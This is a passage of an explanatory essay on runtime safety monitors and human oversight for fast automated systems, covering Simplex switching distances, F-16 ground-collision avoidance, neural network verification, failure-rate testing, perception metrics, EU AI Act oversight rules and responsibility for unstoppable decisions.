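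Suppose a driverless vehicle in a freight yard is heading for a wall at speed v, and the backup controller simply brakes at a. The vehicle can still stop if the wall is at least v²/(2a) away. A monitor that waited for exactly that distance would act too late, because it checks only once every p seconds and each decision needs another d seconds to reach the brakes. If it lets the complex controller continue now, its next decision takes effect after T = p + d. Until then, the complex controller might do the worst possible thing and accelerate at A. The monitor must therefore switch if the distance to the wall is less than

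v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)²/(2a)

This is the safe gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for a stationary car ahead, with the monitor's delay as the response time.

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it could accelerate at 2 m/s² until the brakes engage, a monitor that checks ten times a second and takes another tenth of a second to act must switch to braking when 12.9 metres remain. If the monitor checks only twice a second, it must switch when 18.9 metres remain.

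*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, applies the same idea to more complicated machines. At fixed intervals, its monitor computes every state the robot could reach within a set time, whatever commands it receives. A simpler method, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes as common, shrinks the recoverable region by the largest change in state possible in one time step.

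The formula assumes that the distance, speed and braking strength are exactly right. Since they never are, designers add a margin, and the margin causes needless interventions. Suppose a competent complex controller stops at the wall many times a day. At the tightest point of each approach, it stays outside the switching distance by an average of 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If these distances follow a bell curve, the monitor interrupts it this often:

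| Extra margin | Needless interventions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,300 approaches |
| 0.25 m | 1 in 160 |
| 0.5 m | 1 in 21 |
| 1 m | 1 in 2 |

If the brakes are 10% weaker than expected, the vehicle needs another 1.2 metres to stop. A fixed margin of that size would interrupt three approaches in four. Measuring the brakes every morning would allow a much smaller margin.

### Returning control, and doing without a verified backup

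If the monitor returned control to the complex controller as soon as the vehicle was back outside the switching distance, that controller might drive straight back to it, and control could alternate many times. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time for the backup to stay in charge, long enough for the vehicle to become stable. *SOTER* instead returns control only once the robot is inside a second, stricter region.

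Simplex is a coarse method because it gives full control to one controller or the other. Other designs correct a command slightly or blend the two controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still considers Simplex suitable for small real-time computers. Blended designs are hard to certify, and calculating all reachable states during operation takes a lot of computing.

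The backup does not always have to be proven in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that calculate a safe path during operation and can return to the most recent safe path at any time. The complex controller may act only if a safe path would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, the machine follows the stored path.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that safety checks made while a system runs can replace advance verification of its backup controller. In the paper's simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16 fighters without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee holds only if the model used for the checks correctly predicts how real aircraft move.

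### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force uses a fixed-rule system of this kind with a human pilot as the complex controller. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or distracted, or may be unconscious because a hard turn drained blood from the brain, in which case an alarm does not help.

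The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a database of terrain heights. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The height lost in the pull-up corresponds to the braking distance in the wall example. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 60 degrees and takes one second to roll upright. It loses 173 metres of height in that second. About 4 of the 5 G then bend its path upwards along an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres, and it loses another 510 metres. The recovery therefore takes about 680 metres (2,240 feet). In a 20-degree dive at the same speed, it takes only 130 metres.

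Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) activates based on the time to impact rather than a fixed height. A fixed height would either trigger the system too late in a steep dive or interrupt harmless low flying in a shallow one.

An F-16 crash in April 2018 shows how short that time can be. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot lost consciousness in a steep dive. The aircraft was about 3,500 feet above the ground and falling at 640 feet a second. It could not recover from that dive below 2,300 feet, so recovery had to begin in less than two seconds. The pilot began moving the controls again about one second before impact and died in the crash. The report's executive summary does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash is not evidence about that system.

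### Why preventing a crash comes last

*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

The first requirement prohibits manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or that create a new danger. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, explains that the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's orientation. If it had the orientation wrong, it might pull the aircraft into the ground.

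The second requirement is that the system must not interrupt pilots when they fly low, attack ground targets or fly in close formation. If it kept taking over during normal flying, pilots would turn it off and lose its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* therefore ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. During development, test pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles.

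A fighter in flight has no safe state to fall back on, but it usually has a conscious pilot. The system therefore does nothing in uncertain cases, which leaves a conscious pilot no worse off than if the system were not installed.

A wider choice of escape manoeuvres also reduces needless interventions. Slower aircraft climb less well than fighters but turn more tightly. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives them three options, a straight climb or a climbing turn to the left or right. The monitor can wait to intervene until the last available manoeuvre is about to become impossible, but it must predict three paths instead of one.

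### Pilots saved, and a crash without the system

Before the Air Force introduced Auto GCAS, it tested 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. That is a strong result, but these tests alone could not rule out a failure rate of up to about one in 560 recoveries.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, the Air Force's highest published count. The laboratory reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, when the latest rescue was from July 2020. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, claims 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its *Auto GCAS* page, which is also undated. An Air Force item from May 2026, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground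 collision avoidance system*, reports that the system is being expanded and upgraded but gives no new total.

The FAA VAIL Project makes the stronger claim that F-16s have had no such accident in the more than eight years since the system was introduced. Given the crash in 2018, that can be true only of aircraft in which the system was installed and working.

Auto GCAS failed along with the aircraft's other electronics in South Korea in May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes a partial loss of electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute, the fault disabled the navigation system, the horizon lines in the pilot's display and Auto GCAS. This left the pilot in cloud, unable to tell which way was up and without automatic protection against hitting the ground. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

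### What can be proved about a learned decision?

A monitor limits the damage from bad decisions, and for some small neural networks, researchers can also prove in advance that certain bad decisions never happen. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, related to the systems that advise airline pilots. It can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

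The networks also give advice for situations between the table's entries, and no test can cover every combination of distance, angle and speed. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that can check whether a rule holds for all of these combinations. One such rule is that a network must never advise "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we know which neurons do which, the whole network becomes a simple linear formula, and it is easy to check whether it obeys a rule. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one by one. The Reluplex algorithm considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary, so it can rule out huge groups of combinations together. It ends with either a proof that the network obeys the rule or an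 example that breaks it. Katz and colleagues proved that several rules held and found an example that broke another.

Verifiers have since become much more powerful. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025, can use graphics processors and handle networks with millions of parameters. Since 2022, the competition's problems have included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

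The number of parameters overstates the progress, however, because the properties checked in large networks are usually narrower. A typical one is that the classifier keeps its answer when each pixel of one photograph changes slightly. Such small changes don't switch most neurons on or off, so there are few combinations to check. A proof of this kind does not show that the original answer was right. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a pedestrian.

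Even the ACAS Xu proofs cover only what the network does with the numbers it receives. If a sensor places an approaching aircraft 3 kilometres too far away, the network may give advice that is correct for the wrong position. A proof can allow for a known error by covering, say, every distance within 100 metres of the measured one, but it can't allow for an aircraft that the sensor missed altogether. The rules also apply to one decision at a time, so proving them does not prove that a series of decisions avoids a collision.

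### When the answer does not arrive in time

The monitor can also miss its deadline or fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes, it can stop both the backup and the monitor.

The traditional protection is a *watchdog*, a separate timer that restarts the computer or triggers the backup unless the program keeps resetting it. With a 50-millisecond timer, a complete crash goes unnoticed for at most 50 milliseconds. But the part of the program that resets the timer may keep running after the camera software has frozen, so the program should reset it only when a result based on fresh sensor data has passed through the whole chain. A restart also takes time, during which nothing controls the machine. If it takes half a second, the vehicle in the freight yard travels at least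 another 5 metres, which the switching distance must include.

A watchdog reacts after something has gone wrong, but a fallback has to start early enough to finish before the deadline. Suppose a vehicle needs a new plan within 100 milliseconds, and a simpler fallback calculation takes 20. The computer has to start the fallback by 80 milliseconds. If the main calculation takes 60 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and its run times follow a bell curve, 2.3% of runs are unfinished at 80 milliseconds. Only 0.003% would miss the deadline, so the computer would start the fallback about 700 times for each time it was needed.

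This hardly matters when the fallback is a calculation, because a second processor can run the simpler version every time and discard the result when the full plan arrives. But if the fallback is an emergency stop, a vehicle that makes ten plans a second would stop every four seconds.

Yano and Azumi describe a trade-off between detecting a missed deadline too late to react safely and changing mode unnecessarily. Some methods predict misses better by checking whether each intermediate step has finished on time. According to Yano and Azumi's survey, nobody has yet built such a detector that covers a complete driving system and is efficient enough for production.

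To keep the emergency stop available, one Autoware configuration runs copies of the necessary programs on both the main computer and a second control unit. The stop uses *dead reckoning*, which estimates the vehicle's position from its own movement.

If no new plan arrives, the vehicle can follow the previous one to its end, provided that plan ends with the vehicle stopped. This fallback requires no new calculation, but it is safe only as long as other road users stay within the movements the plan allowed for.

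### Sensors that fail together

A monitor that receives the same wrong data as the complex controller will approve the controller's wrong command. Designers therefore give the monitor its own sensor, although this helps less if both sensors often fail for the same reason.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles, and the vehicle brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one obstacle in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, both miss about one in 900. Halving each sensor's other misses would barely change that figure, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the obstacles that both sensors miss.

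The F-16 in South Korea had a primary and a standby horizon display, and the same power disruption caused both to show wrong data. The pilot compared them several times but could not tell where the horizon was.

A second F-16 from the same base crashed in December 2023. According to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*, the jet's main navigation system failed in cloud, and its standby indicator was already giving errors. A wingman told the pilot how his jet was flying, but the description contradicted the standby indicator and added to the pilot's disorientation. He too ejected. The Air Force has since increased training for instrument failures and is working to limit the effect of brief power fluctuations.

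A *plausibility check* tests whether a reading is physically possible. A car that was 40 metres from a wall a tenth of a second ago cannot be 10 metres from it now. The check needs no extra sensor and catches sudden jumps, like the spikes on Qantas flight 72. It is much weaker against an error that grows slowly, because each reading is consistent with the one before. It can also reject a true reading when something unusual happens, such as a child appearing from behind a van.

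### The monitor depends on perception too

The main objection to runtime assurance for machines that work among people is that proofs and backups are of little use if the monitor's sensors miss an obstacle. The switching formula starts from a distance x, and if a camera fails to detect a glass wall, the monitor applies the formula correctly to the wrong x. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because mountains don't move and are already in its database, though it still needs the aircraft's own position and orientation. The dangerous objects around a car move and are not in any database.

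One reply is to give the monitor a simpler task and a simpler sensor. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest solid object without software to recognise it. In Tempe, a monitor like this would not have had to classify the woman as a pedestrian or a bicycle. But such a monitor may also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag, and its scanner can miss glass or a dark, distant object. Filtering out harmless objects would mean recognising them, which the simpler sensor was meant to avoid.

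Designers can also use pessimistic estimates. If the distance may be wrong by half a metre, the monitor subtracts half a metre. It can also allow for people the sensors haven't detected, by assuming that a child is standing behind every parked van. Suppose a child could step out 5 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second before it brakes at 9 m/s². To stop in time, it can drive at no more than about 22 km/h. This assumption is the strongest protection against a hidden danger because it works without detecting the danger, but the car would have to drive slowly along any street with parked vehicles. It also doesn't protect a person in plain view whom the sensors miss.

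A third approach is to restrict where the machine operates. In a fenced yard with a known map, good lighting and no pedestrians, the monitor has far less to recognise. The system must still detect when those conditions no longer hold, but this is often an easier perception task. For example, detecting fog is easier than detecting a person in it, and a simple switch can detect a break in the fence.

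These measures work best where the limit concerns something the machine can measure directly, such as its own position, speed or total spending. Knight Capital could have enforced its $2 million limit using only its own account balance. For a car among pedestrians, these measures reduce how much the monitor has to recognise, but the remaining error rate still has to be measured in tests on real roads.

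## What oversight is possible when nobody can intervene in time?

Some errors remain however good the backups and monitors are, so someone has to decide whether the error rate is acceptable. Nobody can correct a decision that is over in 50 milliseconds, but people can choose in advance what the machine may do, watch how it behaves over thousands of decisions, and study its records afterwards. This applies to both fixed rules and learned systems, although the evidence is harder to get for learned ones.

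*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who must approve each decision, and is therefore part of the process that produces it, from an overseer, who stands outside that process and can correct it without taking part in every decision. Only the second role is possible when a system must respond in milliseconds, and a correction usually affects the next decision because the current one is already over.

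| When | Who | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manufacturer | Set thresholds and limits, test the system, approve its release |
| Before use | Regulator | Set minimum tests, refuse or restrict approval |
| Before use | Owner or operator | Decide where and when to use the system |
| During use | Operator's control room | Watch error rates across many machines, restrict their use or switch them off |
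| Afterwards | Investigators | Reconstruct what happened from the records |
| Afterwards | Manufacturer and regulator | Change the design, recall it or suspend a function everywhere |

### Thirty million hours without a failure

Before use, the manufacturer needs evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough. Suppose they happen at random at a rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n independent hours is e^(−λn). If n hours pass without a failure, the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is ln 20 / n, or about

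3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing fewer than one failure in ten million hours therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours, which a thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to complete. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test must total about 47 million hours.

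Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made a similar calculation in 2016. They found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

The bound also assumes that the test hours resemble later use and that the system stays the same. Thirty million hours of testing on dry motorways are weak evidence of how the system will respond to children in residential streets. After a software update, the old hours count only to the extent that someone can show the update did not affect the system's behaviour in dangerous cases.

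### Testing only the dangerous moments

Most driving hours contain no danger and so provide little evidence about misses. Testers can save much time by creating dangerous situations on a track or in a simulator. If a pedestrian steps out dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the car fails to respond properly in one in 1,000 of those cases, it fails once in ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 successful tests would be enough to support that claim, instead of 30 million hours on the road.

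The saving depends on knowing how often people step out and how they do it. Suppose a tenth of them wear dark clothes at night, the car fails to detect 5% of that group, and none of the 3,000 tests included such a person. Those cases alone would cause five failures in ten million hours. Using a simulator also assumes that its images affect the neural network in the same way as real ones.

Scenario tests also don't measure false activations in ordinary traffic. The best evidence for those is still many hours of driving, which manufacturers can collect by running new software in customers' cars without letting it brake and recording when it would have done so. This *shadow mode* is safe, but it can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

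### Weighing perception errors by their consequences

The usual scores for object detectors count every error equally, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane costs as much as missing one 10 metres straight ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For an object moving at a constant speed u at a distance R, a car travelling at v with a delay t needs

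(v − u)² / (2·(R − (v − u)·t))

If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a stationary car 30 metres ahead and starts braking 0.3 seconds later, it has to brake at 3.7 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it detects the stationary car only at 15 metres, it has to brake at 8.9 m/s², which is about as hard as it can.

For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss. For a *phantom*, an object that isn't there, it is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. One phantom in the recordings lasted 19 seconds. The car would have braked only gently for it, but would have lost a total of 26 km/h.

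Kaul and colleagues applied this to three detectors on recorded street scenes. The figures below are for cars in one of the two data sets. A miss is critical if it would require braking at 4 m/s² or more.

| | AB3DMOT (laser scanner) | CenterPoint (laser scanner) | BEVFusion (laser scanner and camera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Critical misses | 696 | 764 | 919 |
| Phantoms | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
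| Total speed lost to phantoms | 60,242 m/s | 39,955 m/s | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint produced more phantom objects than AB3DMOT, but the resulting loss of speed would have been a third smaller. Across both data sets, 65 to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error.

The method still greatly overcounts critical misses, because it first selects every object that could physically collide with the car within five seconds, regardless of lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were off the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter filter kept only 2% of the misses, but it can overlook a car that is about to change direction. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify that a system is safe.

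*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy, detection time and the likely result of a collision into one score. The method predicts whether an overlooked object would come closer than the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and estimates the impact speed. An error that would probably kill someone multiplies the score by 0, and one that would do almost no harm multiplies it by 0.9. A single score makes systems easy to compare, but it depends on the multipliers, which are a judgement about how bad each injury is.

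### Who chooses between misses and false alarms

BEVFusion had less than a tenth as many phantoms as AB3DMOT but 32% more critical misses. Part of the difference comes from one setting, the confidence a detector must reach before it reports an object. The researchers used the same value for all three detectors, although each calculates confidence differently. With a lower setting, BEVFusion could find more of the missed cars but also report more phantoms.

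In a production car, an engineer or product manager at the manufacturer makes this choice, subject to a legal minimum. Drivers have little say, and US standard 127 forbids a control that weakens emergency braking below the required level. Pedestrians, who bear most of the harm from a miss, have no say. With an implanted defibrillator, the doctor chooses how long the device waits and can discuss it with the patient. In a hospital, a nurse may be able to change the alarm limit for one bed.

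The choice between risking more false alarms and risking more missed hazards often appears only as a number in the software, such as Uber's one-second pause in Tempe. A regulator or investigator can judge it only if the manufacturer records the expected rate of each error, its likely consequences, and who accepted them.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers harm that vehicles cause when no part has broken, for example because a camera works poorly in low sun. It divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Manufacturers must show that known hazardous situations pose an acceptable risk, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for them after the vehicle goes on sale. The standard lets manufacturers define what risk is acceptable, but they must justify their definition.

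ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and build a structured argument from the evidence. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO must later confirm, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 would apply to AI in safety functions across many industries. ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. It builds on a 2024 technical report that described the options but set no requirements.

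These documents require a manufacturer to explain why its evidence is sufficient, which is useful when counting failures would take 30 million hours. But an argument can be complete and still rest on a wrong estimate of how often people step into the road, and only experience with the system in use can correct the estimate.

### Watching a fleet instead of a car

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers look at many results together and retrain or redesign the system. It also describes a third layer, in which compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. When a decision takes milliseconds, people cannot oversee it in real time, but the other two kinds of oversight are still possible.

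Suppose each of 10,000 cars drives an hour a day and brakes falsely once in 10,000 hours. The control room sees about one case a day. If a faulty update makes false braking ten times as common, the control room sees about ten cases a day, although a single driver would experience only one in almost three years. An alarm set to go off at five or more cases in a day would have a 97% chance of catching the fault on the first day, and false alarms would occur by chance only about every nine months.

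By then, about ten cars have already braked unnecessarily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the general weakness of reviewing overall performance, which can handle large numbers but detects harm to an individual late. A small operator notices even later, because with 100 cars, the first case after the update would take ten days on average to occur.

Missed hazards are harder to supervise than false activations because a car that fails to detect a cyclist sends no alert. The control room learns of the miss from a crash, a complaint or a later check of the recordings. A supervisor also needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones, since hard braking may have saved a child.

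### Does the EU's AI Act require an override?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and makes no exception for fast ones. But it will apply directly to fewer of the systems described here than its wording suggests. Systems that only follow rules written by people generally do not count as AI under the Act. For learned systems, whether Article 14 applies directly depends on the product and on the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

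| Learned system | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in running a power grid | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes, unless the Commission limits it because medical-device law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine guard | Not directly; the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency braking, aircraft collision avoidance | Not directly; vehicle and aviation law have to take up the requirements | No date in the Act |
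| Trading program | No, trading is not on the Act's high-risk list | None |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the two main dates, which replace the original ones because the technical standards and national authorities were late. A model on the market before its date does not have to comply unless its design changes, so some devices may remain outside Article 14 for years.

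Suppose a defibrillator uses a neural network to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm. The patient is unconscious and no doctor is present, so nobody can override the shock. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to override an output and stop the system in a safe state.

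The text leaves room for a built-in limit to replace an override. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider may build them into the system. The list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which hardly describes an override that nobody could use or a stop button that leaves a patient without a heartbeat. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* also supports this reading, because an overseer, as the paper uses the term, need not take part in every decision.

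The article, however, calls for oversight by "natural persons". A cap on the number of shocks is a safety feature, and it becomes part of human oversight only if someone can see how the device behaves and change it. The better reading is therefore that built-in limits can replace a person's ability to override a single shock, but not human supervision of the device. A doctor would still choose the settings, review the device's recordings, and reprogram it or switch off the shock function if it performed badly.

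That is an interpretation, and no court has tested it because the rules do not yet apply. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human oversight as a condition for compliance, and adding a person does not remove a system's high-risk status.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also calls for built-in guardrails that halt or change a system's actions in conditions it cannot handle. It considers it insufficient for operators to know the system's weaknesses. But it regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. A fast system leaves no time for that kind of oversight.

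### Trading programs and missile defence

EU rules on algorithmic trading already deal with decisions that nobody can approve one by one. A trading firm must test its algorithms, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially changed one. Automatic controls then block orders that are too large, too numerous or too far from the market price. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

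US rules focus mainly on the brokers that give traders access to the market. Since 2010, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. People who design trading algorithms for brokers must also register and pass an exam. For futures, the CFTC dropped a plan for detailed rules on trading firms in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

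The EU rules cover more of an algorithm's life cycle, but limits on single orders provide most of the protection in both the EU and the US. A server running at the pace of Knight Capital's faulty one would have sent about 7,400 orders before an alert that took five seconds to arrive. The US rule was already in force when Knight failed, but the firm had no control that enforced its own limit.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exception covers operator-supervised defences that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous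 to handle one at a time. These defences may target only equipment, such as missiles, and not people.

If a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away flying towards it at 680 metres a second, the missile arrives in 29 seconds. The crew might have time to approve a response to one such missile, but not to a dozen at once. The main human decisions come earlier, when the commander switches on the automatic mode and restricts it to a direction, a period and certain kinds of target. An operator must still be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Restricting targets to equipment does not protect an aircraft's crew if the computer mistakes the aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003.

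### Records that are fast enough

Reviewing a decision afterwards requires a detailed enough record. Under US rules, event data recorders in cars have long had to store the last five seconds before a crash, with speed and braking recorded twice a second. In the example of the child stepping out, the car has 0.8 seconds, so the recorder would take only one or two readings, too few to show whether the car braked 150 milliseconds late. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The required data still do not include how the camera software interpreted the scene.

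These recorders also save nothing after most false activations. The law requires them to store data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but even the hardest braking on a dry road changes it by only about 5 km/h in that time. Unless the manufacturer chooses to record more, the driver's account is the only evidence that the car braked for a shadow.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars and systems that steer and control speed together. The requirement does not cover emergency braking on its own. The reports also depend on the company's honesty. After a 2023 accident in San Francisco, Cruise gave NHTSA a report that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and later admitted in a criminal case that the report was false.

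Someone also has to read the records. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing the chats of an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and never became sure that their corrections mattered, even after the researchers improved the software. The group was small and nobody's safety was at stake, but people who check thousands of harmless braking events are likely to have the same problem. They could at least be told which of their findings changed the product.

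When the records show a serious fault, the strongest response is to suspend the function everywhere. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change how they respond to a collision. One accident was enough to justify this because all the cars shared the fault it revealed.

However, switching off a faulty function can do more harm than the fault. Suppose that after a bad update, emergency braking in a fleet still prevents 40 injuries a month but also causes 15. Suspending it would result in 25 more injuries a month. Returning to the previous software is better if the manufacturer has kept a version that still works with the rest of the car.

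### Who answers for a decision nobody could stop?

People disagree about whether such oversight keeps anyone responsible. Some argue that whoever approves a system's release is responsible for what it does, because they know it will act alone, choose its limits and could have refused, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for leaving the gate open. Others object that this holds people responsible for events they could not control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can predict their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it.

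Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says a company should not use a human overseer to deflect accountability for its system's decisions. In the Tempe case, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which had designed the system.

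Suppose a family car brakes hard on a motorway for the shadow of a bridge, and a van hits it from behind. Tests before release had shown one such false activation in 100,000 hours. A manager had accepted that rate for a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, which means 3,000 false activations a year.

The manager had never heard of this bridge and could not have prevented this particular crash. But she chose a rate that made crashes like it practically certain, and she could have asked for more testing or gentler braking. It is fair to hold her and the company responsible for that choice. If the same setting prevents many more injuries than it causes, the choice may have been right. In that case, she should explain it and the company should compensate the victims.

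The objection is right about the driver. She did not choose the threshold, could not weaken the function, and had no time to stop it. Blaming her for being behind the wheel would mainly protect the manufacturer. Her case would be different if she had ignored a warning light or a recall for months, because she could have acted on either. The van's driver can also be held responsible for following too closely, but not for the shadow.

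If the tests were thorough and nobody had reason to expect this kind of shadow to matter, Matthias seems right that no individual deserves blame for the first crash. The victims may still be compensated, because under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The excuse no longer holds after the first report of such a crash, because the company then knows about the shadow, and whoever leaves the software unchanged has made a new decision with plenty of time to think.
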